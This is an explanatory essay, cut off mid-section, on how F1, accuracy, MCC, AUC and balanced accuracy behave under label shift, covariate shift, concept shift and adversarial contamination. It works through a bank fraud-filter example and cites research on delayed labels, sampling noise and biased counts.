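# Do F1 and other standard classifier metrics reveal distribution shift and adversarial inputs?

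## What do classifier metrics measure, and what can change once a classifier is in use?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as payments into fraudulent or honest and emails into spam or not spam. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Before using a classifier, its developers run it on a separate set of labelled examples, called the test set, and use a number to summarize how well its answers match the labels. The number is usually accuracy, the share of answers that are right, or the F1-score, which takes both missed cases and false alarms into account.

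That number describes the classifier's performance on the test set, but in use the classifier receives other inputs. A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs and labels in the test set and those that occur in use. Some of the new inputs may also be adversarial, meaning that someone wrote, altered or picked them to make the classifier get them wrong. Whether F1 reveals either of these depends on what F1 counts, which data people compute it from, and when they compute it.

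### One filter, four counts

Suppose a bank's fraud filter checks 10,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It flags 1,000 payments, and 800 of those are fraudulent. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the payments by whether they were fraudulent and whether the filter flagged them.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 true positives (TP) | 200 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
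| Honest | 200 false positives (FP) | 8,800 true negatives (TN) | 9,000 |

"Positive" here means fraud. Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are actually positive, in this case 10%. The common metrics are ratios of the four counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Fraud filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all payments sorted correctly | (TP+TN)/(TP+FN+FP+TN) | 0.96 |
| Recall, or true positive rate | share of real fraud that the filter flags | TP/(TP+FN) | 0.80 |
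| False positive rate | share of honest payments that the filter wrongly flags | FP/(FP+TN) | 0.022 |
| Precision | share of flagged payments that are fraud | TP/(TP+FP) | 0.80 |
| F1-score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) | 0.80 |

Accuracy overstates how well the filter works. A program that never flagged anything would be right about all 9,000 honest payments and have an accuracy of 0.90, but it would catch no fraud. Its F1 would be 0, which is much of the reason people use F1 when positives are rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the smaller of the two, so a classifier needs both to be high to get a high F1.

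The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, that F1 changes if one swaps which class counts as positive. If honest payments are the positive class, the same filter making the same mistakes has an F1 of 0.98.

Averaging across classes produces more versions of F1. Micro averaging computes one score from the pooled counts of all classes. Macro averaging computes a score for each class and takes the plain mean. For the fraud filter, the macro F1 is 0.89 and the micro F1 is 0.96, the same as accuracy. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that micro F1 always equals accuracy when all classes are pooled in this way. The same filter therefore has an F1 of 0.80, 0.89, 0.96 or 0.98, depending on the convention. Opitz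 also describes two formulas that are both called "macro F1" and can differ by as much as 0.5.

A classifier usually bases each flag on a score. The filter scores every payment, and the bank flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more legitimate payments. A confusion matrix therefore describes a classifier's results at one particular threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

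Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The threshold is low, at 10%, on the assumption that the benefit of operating properly on one malignant tumour outweighs the harm of up to nine unnecessary advanced operations. Among 894 women, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, giving a recall of 0.95, a false positive rate of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.82. The fraud filter has nearly the same F1, but its false positive rate is one-sixteenth as high.

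The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a popular metric that doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. A change in use that lowered all scores without changing their order would likewise leave fewer women at or above the threshold, but the AUC would stay the same.

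### How the inputs can change

Researchers sort distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Here, x is an input (everything the bank knows about a payment) and y is its true label. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the standard definitions of covariate shift and label shift, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists concept shift alongside them.

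- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, while the probability of each label for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. The bank launches a student account and small late-night payments pour in, but a payment of any given description is as likely to be fraud as it ever was.
- **Label shift:** the prevalence, P(y), changes, while each class looks the same as before, so P(x|y) is fixed. A leak of card numbers doubles the amount of fraud, and the new frauds look just like the old ones.
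- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) changes. Small gift-card purchases used to be honest, and now thieves make them to test stolen cards. In the strict version P(x) stays fixed, so the payments look exactly as they did and only the truth behind them is different.

Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse, since doubling the fraud also changes the mix of payments. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given payment is fraud stays the same, whereas under label shift it rises when fraud becomes more common, because thieves now make a larger share of the payments that look like it. Moreo links covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the label, and label shift to problems where the label causes the inputs. Disease is the standard example of a label that causes the inputs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes hospitals with different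 disease rates whose patients show identical symptoms.

Label shift can change precision, F1 and accuracy even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose fraud doubles to 2,000 in 10,000 payments, but the payments within each class are like those before. Recall stays at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.022. The filter now catches 1,600 frauds, misses 400 and wrongly flags about 178 honest payments. Precision rises to 0.90 and F1 to 0.85, while accuracy falls to 0.94. F1 has improved even though the bank is missing twice as much fraud. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, note that accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on prevalence. They recommend monitoring recall and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) to tell a worse classifier from a change in the class mix.

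Real shifts rarely come so clean. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate and label shift owe their popularity partly to being easy to compute with, and critics find them insufficient on their own for common tasks; that paper studies shifts in which one follows the other. There are also changes in the data that are not changes in the world. If a software update starts sending amounts in cents where the filter expects euros, the inputs have changed, but the relation the filter ought to learn has not. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats this as data corruption and warns that adapting to it is an error, although a monitor that watches only the error rate can mistake it for concept shift. (Much of this literature uses "drift" for "shift", and "prior probability shift" for label shift.)

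These changes don't necessarily raise the classifier's error. A shift is harmful if it does and benign otherwise. The student payments, for example, may well be easy for the filter to sort.

### Inputs from an adversary

Thieves also study filters. The simplest way to describe their effect is a mixture that statisticians know as Huber's contamination model. Live inputs come from the distribution

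(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the ordinary stream of payments, Q is whatever distribution the adversary likes, and ε is the adversary's share. With ε = 0.01, about 100 of the 10,000 payments are the adversary's. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, presents the model for datasets from which someone wants to estimate a quantity such as a mean. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) applies the same mixture to the samples a detector sees in use, each of which falls into the adversary's hands with probability ε. That second reading is what adversarial contamination means here.

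Huber's adversary can only add inputs. Kamath also describes a stronger adversary who looks at the samples before choosing which to replace, and so can also remove inconvenient inputs. Both cause a distribution shift in the formal sense, but the adversary designs the shift to produce particular errors.

ε measures how much of the stream the adversary controls, which is separate from how well the attacks work. For the latter there is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended error. Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, vary the share of attacked images in a test set, under the name "adversarial ratio", and remark that the literature has not settled on one definition of attack success.

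The value of ε in practice is hard to estimate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. That is about 2% of the uncertain cases, which doesn't give the share in the whole stream. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research papers. The taxonomy also reports that ID.me, a face recognition service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some using masks and others deepfakes. Without the total number of checks, we can't calculate ε from that figure either.

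Adversarial contamination, which leaves the training data and the stored test set unchanged, differs from two problems with similar names. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this from evasion, where the attacker changes the inputs to a trained classifier. In work on language models, "contamination" usually means that benchmark questions have leaked into the training data, which inflates a model's score before anyone uses it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, together with their reference solutions. The model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 when the leaked examples were counted as wrong.

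### Errors further down the line

A bank uses the output of a fraud filter to block payments, staff a review team and report how much fraud there was. Downstream error is the error in a result that depends on the classifier's output. In this example the result is the fraud count, and in other applications it may be a regression coefficient, a cost or the path of a vehicle.

The error in a fraud count need not track the classifier's own error. On the original 10,000 payments, the filter raises 1,000 flags and there are 1,000 frauds. A bank that counts flags therefore gets the total right even though the filter misclassified 400 payments, because the 200 misses and 200 false alarms cancel. After fraud doubles, the filter raises about 1,778 flags for 2,000 frauds, so the count is about 222 short even though F1 has gone up. Moreo notes that this way of counting, known as "classify and count",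 is biased under label shift.

### Stored scores, fresh scores and alarms

Asking whether F1 reveals a shift or an attack runs together three questions, and the answer differs for each.

"The F1" is often a score that somebody computed once, on a test set, and wrote in a report. It is calculated from a fixed list of predictions and a fixed list of labels, so changes in live payments don't affect it. It will stay at 0.80 until someone changes the classifier or the test set. It can be a fair estimate of live performance as long as live data resemble the test data, but it contains no information about whether they still do.

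A fresh score is one that the bank recomputes on newly labelled live data. It may stay the same even when the four counts change, because those changes can offset one another in F1. It can also rise and make the classifier look better, as it did when fraud doubled.

F1 is also out of date by the time it can be computed, because the true labels arrive late. A bank learns that it let a fraud through when the customer disputes the charge, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts that delay at 30 to 180 days. Payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more when they evaluate fraud models, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). A newly computed F1 therefore describes payments made months earlier. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how such delays can keep a decline from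 being detected. In its simulation, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and an alarm was set to go off once precision had dropped by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began, and with labels a week late, it lagged by several simulation steps. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for the mental-health outcomes the paper considers, it never went off before the simulation ended.

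Some labels never arrive: Prati and de Faria note that lenders learn whether a loan goes bad only for the applicants they accept. The fraud filter has the same problem if the bank blocks every payment it flags. Disputes then cover only the 9,000 payments that passed, of which 200 were fraudulent. The bank can calculate that about 2.2% of passed payments were fraud, but it cannot compute precision, recall or F1, because the true and false positives are all among the blocked payments. To estimate those metrics, it would have to investigate at least a sample of the blocked payments.

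A short time window may also contain no fraud, which makes recall zero divided by zero. Much software then fills in a 0 or a 1 without warning, so the recall on a dashboard jumps even when the classifier's performance hasn't changed. Such windows can be common when cases arrive in bursts. When Prati and de Faria simulated bursts for a class that makes up about 8% of a stream, 57.6% of 60-item windows contained none of that class. With independent arrivals, the figure would be less than 1%.

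Because of delays like these, companies want a label-free alarm, which monitors the inputs or the classifier's outputs and goes off when they stop looking normal. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, built one at American Express from statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment. (Other methods try to estimate accuracy or F1 itself before labels arrive, but they need further assumptions.) A label-free alarm can be prompt, but the change it detects may be harmless. It also misses some changes, and better engineering won't fix that. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation* reports from earlier work that, without labels, the only detectable drift is a change in P(x). If thieves take over the gift-card purchases one for one, the payments look just as they did before, and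 an alarm that monitors only payments can't detect the change.

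## How can F1 stay the same while the errors change?

Suppose the bank receives the labels for a new batch of 10,000 payments and computes an F1 of 0.80, the same as on the test set. That is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because many different confusion matrices have an F1 of 0.80. Even with the total fixed, three of the four counts in the matrix can vary freely. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, count 176,851 possible matrices for a test set of only 100 items.

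Rearranging the formula for F1 shows what a score of 0.80 does pin down:

TP / (FP + FN) = F1 / (2(1 − F1)).

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) point out this reading in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*. At F1 = 0.80 the right-hand side is 2, so the filter catches two frauds for every error it makes. The kind of error, the number of honest payments, the amount of fraud and the customers harmed by the mistakes can all change while this ratio, and therefore F1, stays the same.

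### Trading misses for false alarms

Two other filters each check 10,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. A cautious filter catches 700 frauds, misses 300 and raises 50 false alarms. An aggressive one catches 900, misses 100 and raises 350 false alarms. Both make one error for every two frauds they catch, so both have an F1 of 0.80, like the original filter. But the cautious filter flags 750 payments and the aggressive one flags 1,250. If a missed fraud costs the bank €500 and a false alarm €10, the cautious filter's errors cost €150,500 and the aggressive filter's cost €53,500.

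The rate of exchange follows from the formula. Write R for the number of real frauds and G for the number of flags. Since R = TP + FN and G = TP + FP, the denominator 2TP + FP + FN is simply R + G, and

F1 = 2TP / (R + G).

If the filter misses one more fraud, TP and G each fall by one. To keep F1 the same, the filter must then raise (2 − F1)/F1 fewer false alarms. At F1 = 0.80 this is 1.5, a ratio that comes from the F1 formula and that nobody at the bank chose. The cautious filter matches this ratio, since it misses 100 more frauds than the original and raises 150 fewer false alarms.

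The same formula limits the trade, because TP cannot exceed R or G. Every true positive is both a real fraud and a flagged case.

- If the filter flags too little (G ≤ R), then TP ≤ G, so F1 ≤ 2G/(R + G). Solving for G/R gives G/R ≥ F1/(2 − F1).
- If it flags too much (G ≥ R), then TP ≤ R, so F1 ≤ 2R/(R + G). Solving for G/R gives G/R ≤ (2 − F1)/F1.

At a given F1, the ratio of flagged cases to real positives can lie anywhere from F1/(2 − F1) to (2 − F1)/F1. At an F1 of 0.80, that is 0.67 to 1.50. With 1,000 frauds, a filter reaches the lower end if it raises 667 flags and all of them are right, and the upper end if it raises 1,500 flags that include every fraud. Using the number of flags to estimate the number of frauds can therefore give a figure that is a third too low or half too high. The range narrows slowly as F1 rises, to 0.82–1.22 at 0.90 and 0.90–1.11 at 0.95.

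The lower end equals TP/(TP + FP + FN), the Jaccard coefficient. Hand and colleagues call it F* and recommend it as easier to interpret than F1. It is the share of correctly flagged payments among all payments that are fraudulent, flagged or both. F* always rises and falls with F1, so switching to it changes none of the above.

Nor does the weighted version of F1 solve the problem. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write it,

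Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP),

where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. That lets the bank pick a rate of exchange closer to its real costs, which is worth doing. Misses and false alarms can still offset each other, only at the new rate.

### Honest payments that pass

David Powers, a computer scientist and longtime critic of F1, considers its omission of true negatives one of its main faults. In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) notes that the number of true negatives can go from zero to nearly all the examples without changing the score.

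The fraud filter's F1 stays at 0.80 as long as it has 800 catches, 200 misses and 200 false alarms, however many legitimate payments it passes. If the bank starts sending 90,000 salary transfers through the filter and all of them pass, the false positive rate drops from 2.2% to 0.2%. If instead every legitimate payment that the filter used to pass is removed, only the 200 it flags are left, and the false positive rate rises to 100%. The filter is then worse than guessing at telling fraud from legitimate payments.

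The standard defence of F1 is that a fixed test set has a known number of negatives, so each extra false alarm means one fewer true negative, and F1 counts false alarms. Powers replies that F1's dependence on true negatives is only indirect and breaks down when there are no true positives. The defence seems good enough for a stored test set, but it fails for live payments, where the number of honest payments isn't fixed.

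F1 leaves out true negatives by design. It comes from research on search engines, where there are too many irrelevant documents to count and it doesn't matter how many the engine left out. Powers accepts F1 for problems in which only one class matters. F1 becomes misleading when the negatives matter too, especially if positives are common. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). If 10% of cases are fraud, that is only 0.18, but if 90% are, it is 0.947. Powers came across the problem in software that labels words by their part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and systems could raise their F-score by always guessing "noun", even though they then missed every verb.

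Sitarz (2022), in *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach*, constructs a case with the same prevalence. Of 10,000 items, 9,000 are positive. The classifier flags 8,991 of the positives and 950 of the 1,000 negatives. Its F1 is 0.949, only 0.002 higher than if it flagged every item.

### More fraud and more misses

So far the amount of fraud has stayed at 1,000 in 10,000. To see what happens when it changes, write F1 in terms of recall r, false positive rate f and prevalence π. Dividing the top and bottom of 2TP/(R + G) by R gives

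F1 = 2r / (r + 1 + f(1 − π)/π).

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) uses an equivalent formula. The last term in the denominator is the number of false alarms per real fraud. For the original filter, it is 0.022 × 9 = 0.20. If fraud doubles to 20% of payments, the term falls to 0.022 × 4 = 0.089. This is why F1 rose to 0.85 in the earlier example, and the filter can then get worse at catching fraud before F1 falls back to its original value.

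How much worse? Solving for recall gives

r = F1/(2 − F1) × (1 + f(1 − π)/π).

If F1 stays at 0.80 while prevalence doubles, recall is r = 0.667 × 1.089 = 0.726, and the filter misses about 548 frauds instead of 200.

A single event can make fraud more common and lower recall, which push F1 in opposite directions. If thieves discover a new method and use it for 1,000 extra frauds, the filter might still catch 80% of the old kind but only 65% of the new kind. The two effects would cancel exactly only by luck, but coming close is enough to avoid a dashboard alert. If prevalence rose further, recall could fall towards 0.667 at the same F1, provided the false positive rate stayed the same.

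### Averages over customers and classes

A pooled score can also hide a failure in one group. The original results can be split into regular customers, with 900 of the frauds, and students, with 100. At first the filter has a recall and a precision of 0.80 in each group, but then it starts to fail on student accounts.

| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers, before | 720 | 180 | 180 | 0.80 |
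| Students, before | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Regular customers, after | 760 | 140 | 150 | 0.84 |
| Students, after | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0.29 |
| Everyone, after | 780 | 220 | 170 | 0.80 |

Recall for students fell from 0.80 to 0.20, but F1 stayed the same because recall for everybody else rose by four percentage points, with slightly fewer false alarms. The smaller the group, the smaller the gain needed to offset such a drop.

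Macro F1, the plain average over classes, keeps a big class from dominating the average, but a gain in one class can still offset a loss in another. Opitz gives an example from a 2017 competition in which teams sorted tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Three of the leading systems had the same macro F1, 66.0 out of 100. One had recalls of 87.8, 51.4 and 65.2 for the three classes, and another had 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8. Someone who cared about the second class would have had good reason to prefer the latter system, but could not have learned this from macro F1.

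Weighted F1, which averages the class scores in proportion to class size, is worse for this purpose. For the fraud filter, it puts 90% of the weight on honest payments. If the filter stopped flagging anything, F1 would be 0 for fraud and 0.947 for honest payments, and weighted F1 would be 0.85. Opitz also proves that an additional error can increase weighted F1.

Powers objects to averaging F1 at all. Recall is a share of the real positives and precision is a share of the flagged items, so each can be averaged over a clear population. F1 is a share of the average of those two counts, which corresponds to no actual set of payments. The objection seems fair as a point about what the average means, but the tweets are better evidence of the practical problem.

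### Noise from a small sample

Labels cost money, so the bank may check only 500 randomly chosen payments rather than 10,000. A typical sample contains 40 caught frauds, 10 missed frauds, 10 false alarms and 440 true negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.80. This is an estimate, and the filter's true F1 could be higher or lower.

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, set out the calculation. True negatives do not enter F1, so only the other ν = TP + FP + FN items carry information, here 60 of the 500. Among those 60, the share of true positives is the F* from above, 40/60 = 0.667. This is an ordinary proportion with variance

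F*(1 − F*)/ν = 0.667 × 0.333 / 60 = 0.0037,

and so a standard error of 0.061. F1 is a function of that proportion, F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*). The delta method, a standard approximation, treats the function as a straight line near the observed value, which means multiplying the standard error by the slope. The slope is 2/(1 + F*)² = 0.72, so the standard error of F1 is 0.72 × 0.061 ≈ 0.044. Put in terms of F1 alone, the variance is

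F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2ν).

A 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.80, runs from about 0.71 to 0.89. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 0.062, so F1 could fall from 0.80 one month to 0.70 the next by chance alone. Chance can also hide a real decline. If the filter's true F1 had dropped to 0.75, a sample of this size would still give an F1 of 0.80 or more about one time in six. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take roughly 9,600 labelled payments.

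Even the interval is a bit optimistic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and only 60 of the bank's 500 labelled payments count towards F1. (The paper's derivation starts from all four cells and finds that the slope with respect to true negatives is exactly zero.) Lam and colleagues point out that the simple interval can extend above 1, and that it has zero width when a sample contains no errors, however small the sample. They recommend computing a Wilson interval, a better-behaved interval for proportions, for F* and converting its ends to F1. For the 500 payments, that gives 0.70 to 0.87.

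Lovell and colleagues point out that in benchmarks, this kind of uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between the ranked classifiers. They add that a big test set does not help much if the class of interest is rare in it.

### When F1 moves and the classifier has not changed

F1 can also change when the filter's error rates don't, which is just as much of a problem for anyone using it as an alarm. Doubling the fraud raised F1 with an unchanged filter, and a fall in prevalence can change it much more. With the same recall and false positive rate, F1 is 0.88 at 50% fraud, 0.72 at 5% and 0.40 at 1%.

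*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that F1 depends on prevalence only through precision. In one scenario that Baygin and colleagues compute, precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as prevalence goes from 50% to 0.1%, while the error rate in each class stays the same.

A picture helps to see what this does to comparisons. Plot each classifier as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis (the ROC space, from which the AUC takes its name). All the points that share an F1 value then lie on a straight line. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, show that the lines for different F1 values all meet at one point outside the plot, at a false positive rate of −π/(1 − π) and a recall of 0. At 10% fraud, the line for F1 = 0.80 is

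r = 0.667 + 6f,

and the original, cautious and aggressive filters all sit on it. When prevalence changes, the meeting point moves and the lines tilt. At 20% fraud the line for 0.80 becomes r = 0.667 + 2.67f, and the three filters, which have not moved, are no longer tied.

The F1 ranking of two classifiers can reverse without either classifier changing. If fraud rises to 20%, the aggressive filter scores 0.88 and the cautious one 0.81. If fraud falls to 5%, the aggressive filter scores 0.68 and the cautious one 0.78. According to Piérard and colleagues, ranking by F1 amounts to ranking by precision when positives become very rare, and to ranking by recall when nearly everything is positive. Some of this is reasonable, because false alarms make up a larger share of alerts when fraud is rare. But a team that chose its filter by F1 may have chosen the wrong one if the fraud rate in its test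 set didn't match the rate in actual use.

A recent medical example shows how a shift can create a false appearance of improvement. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, trained models to predict diabetes on 316 patients aged 29 or younger and tested them on 372 older patients. Diabetes was more common in the older group (49.5%) than in the younger one (21.2%). The baseline was a logistic regression, which gives each patient a probability of diabetes. They compared it with a logistic regression in which language models had suggested how strongly each factor, such as blood glucose, should count.

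With the usual threshold of 0.5, the rival's F1 was higher by 0.089, with a 95% interval of 0.039 to 0.143. The researchers then chose a threshold for each model, including the baseline, by cross-validation on the younger patients, which means repeatedly holding back part of the training data as a test. The chosen threshold was 0.25. The baseline's F1 among the older patients rose from about 0.56 to 0.7236, well above the 0.6472 that the rival had reached at 0.5, and the rival no longer had a significant advantage. The same thing happened on a heart disease dataset. None of the eight significant F1 gains across the two datasets remained significant.

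Langseth and colleagues explain that the baseline gave too few of the older patients a probability above 0.5, while the rival's more extreme probabilities happened to put it closer to a suitable threshold. They attribute this to the change in prevalence, which must be a large part of the cause. It may not be the whole cause, because the threshold of 0.25 came from the younger patients alone, so 0.5 was already a poor choice for F1 before anything shifted. The rival did have a real advantage, since its probabilities were more accurate on average.

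In the second example, F1 rises as the data get worse. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Materials Data Quality Assessment via Domain Knowledge and Graph-Structured Learning*, built a screen to find faulty records in crystal structure databases before anyone trains a model on them. They corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the records and measured how well the screen, which here used a set of physical and statistical rules, detected the corrupted records, which count as positives.

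| Share of records corrupted | F1 of the screen | F1 expected from fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| 30% | 0.931 | 0.934 |
| 50% | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The scores in the middle column rise with corruption, but the right-hand column suggests that the screen itself did not work better on dirtier data. At 50% corruption, it found practically every corrupted record and also threw out about 304 of 5,000 clean ones, a false positive rate of 6%. Putting a recall of 1 and that false positive rate into the prevalence formula reproduces the F1 scores at 10% and 30% almost exactly. Liang and colleagues report the number of discarded records only for the 50% case, so the constant error rates are an inference from this fit. If that inference is right, the clean share of the discarded records fell from about a third at 10% corruption to about 6% at 50% simply because there were fewer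 clean records to throw out.

### What the other metrics miss

Would another summary score have done better? The table applies four of them to the fraud filters from this section. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the share of honest payments that pass. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the filter's answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

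It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

| | Missed frauds | False alarms | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 200 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.960 | 0.889 | 0.778 |
| Cautious filter | 300 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.965 | 0.847 | 0.791 |
| Aggressive filter | 100 | 350 | 0.80 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.781 |
| Fraud doubles, recall falls to 0.726 | 548 | 178 | 0.80 | 0.927 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
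| Fraud doubles, filter unchanged | 400 | 178 | 0.85 | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.814 |

Accuracy depends only on how many answers are right and how many are wrong. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) prove in *LxCIM* that any metric that treats both kinds of right answer alike, and both kinds of wrong answer alike, is a function of those totals, and so carries the same information as accuracy on a given test set. Replacing a false alarm with a missed fraud therefore leaves accuracy unchanged. If the original filter missed 400 frauds and raised no false alarms, its accuracy would still be 0.960, although F1 would drop to 0.75. Accuracy also falls in the last row, where the filter is unchanged.

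Balanced accuracy is the only one of the four that returns to its original value in that row. Baygin and colleagues held the error rates constant and found that 11 of 22 metrics change with prevalence, including F1, accuracy and MCC. The other 11, including balanced accuracy, do not. This stability is the main argument of *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which concerns language models that grade the output of other models. *Balanced Accuracy* rejects F1 for that job because F1 leaves out true negatives, and macro F1 because a few errors on the larger class can shift it greatly when the other class is rare.

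The drawback is that balanced accuracy can stay high even when false alarms far outnumber the real cases. In another of Sitarz's examples, 50 of 10,000 items are positive and the classifier correctly classifies about 90% of each class. Balanced accuracy is 0.90, yet 995 of the 1,040 flags are false, and F1 is 0.083. F1 would be less misleading for whoever has to work through those flags.

MCC uses all four counts and stays the same when the two classes are swapped, so it avoids two of F1's faults. In the extreme case where the filter flags all 200 honest payments, F1 is 0.80 and MCC is −0.20. In the less extreme cases in the table, MCC does little better than F1. It differs by only 0.01 between the cautious and the aggressive filter, and it falls by less than 0.02 when the filter misses 548 frauds instead of 200. It also rises when fraud doubles and the filter stays the same. Lovell and colleagues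 note that MCC's advocates advise against using it to compare classifiers on different datasets, or on data with an unrepresentative prevalence. This advice applies to live data after a shift, which are a different dataset.

The AUC depends on neither prevalence nor the threshold. The original, cautious and aggressive filters could be one model with three different thresholds, and they would then have the same AUC. This makes the AUC useful when the threshold is what makes F1 misleading. Among the older diabetes patients, F1 seemed to show a dramatic improvement over the baseline, but the AUC was nearly the same for both models, at 0.773 for the baseline and 0.780 for its rival.

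But in use a classifier has a threshold, and the threshold may be what fails. One version of the crystal screen spread each record's suspicion score to related records before applying a threshold. Over five repeated runs, its average precision had a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.005, while its F1 had a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Average precision, like AUC, depends only on how the records are ranked, so it could not show the failure that F1 did. The ranking was about equally good every time, but the threshold, which Liang and colleagues had set on a separate batch of records, worked in some runs and went badly wrong in others.

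## When does a stable score hide a wrong count or a wrong regression?

Many people use classifiers to count items or compare groups, and don't need the right label for any particular item. A bank may want to know how much fraud there was last month, and a political scientist may want to know whether one party's speeches are more hostile than another's. Each false positive (FP) adds one to a count and each false negative (FN) takes one away, so the count is wrong by FP − FN, whereas F1 depends on FP + FN.

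### Counting flags

With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f as before, the filter on average flags a share q of all payments:

q = πr + (1 − π)f.

The first term is the frauds it catches and the second is its false alarms. If the bank uses q as its estimate of π, the error is

q − π = (1 − π)f − π(1 − r),

which is false alarms minus misses, as a share of all payments. When fraud becomes more common, there are more frauds to miss and fewer honest payments to flag by mistake. The two terms balance at only one prevalence, f/(f + 1 − r). For the fraud filter this is 0.022/(0.022 + 0.20) = 0.10, the prevalence in its test set. The table shows what happens at other prevalences if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

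| Frauds in 10,000 payments | Flags | Error of the count | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | +200% | 0.40 |
| 500 | 611 | +22% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 1,778 | −11% | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 4,111 | −18% | 0.88 |

F1 rises all the way down the table, but the count is right only in the middle. In the earlier example, where fraud doubles, the count is 11% too low.

Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, derives these formulas and compares a classifier that counts correctly at only one prevalence to a broken clock. Tasche also shows that under label shift, the error of the count can't exceed the larger of the false positive rate and the miss rate. For the fraud filter, that limit is 20 percentage points. The guarantee is weak when fraud is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the error is 2 percentage points, which is well within the limit but twice the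 real amount of fraud.

Some researchers have tried to train classifiers specifically for counting, so that the result needs no adjustment. Tasche examines one such proposal, which picks the classifier with the best combination of recall and count accuracy on the training data. In an idealised example with 25% positives, one version of the rule picked a classifier that flagged more than 25%, so the count was wrong on the training data, even before any shift. Tasche concludes that counting without adjustment can work if the prevalence in use is about the same as in training. That is of little help when the reason for counting is that the prevalence may have changed.

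### Adjusting the count

If the bank knows r and f, it can solve the formula for q to get the prevalence:

π = (q − f)/(r − f).

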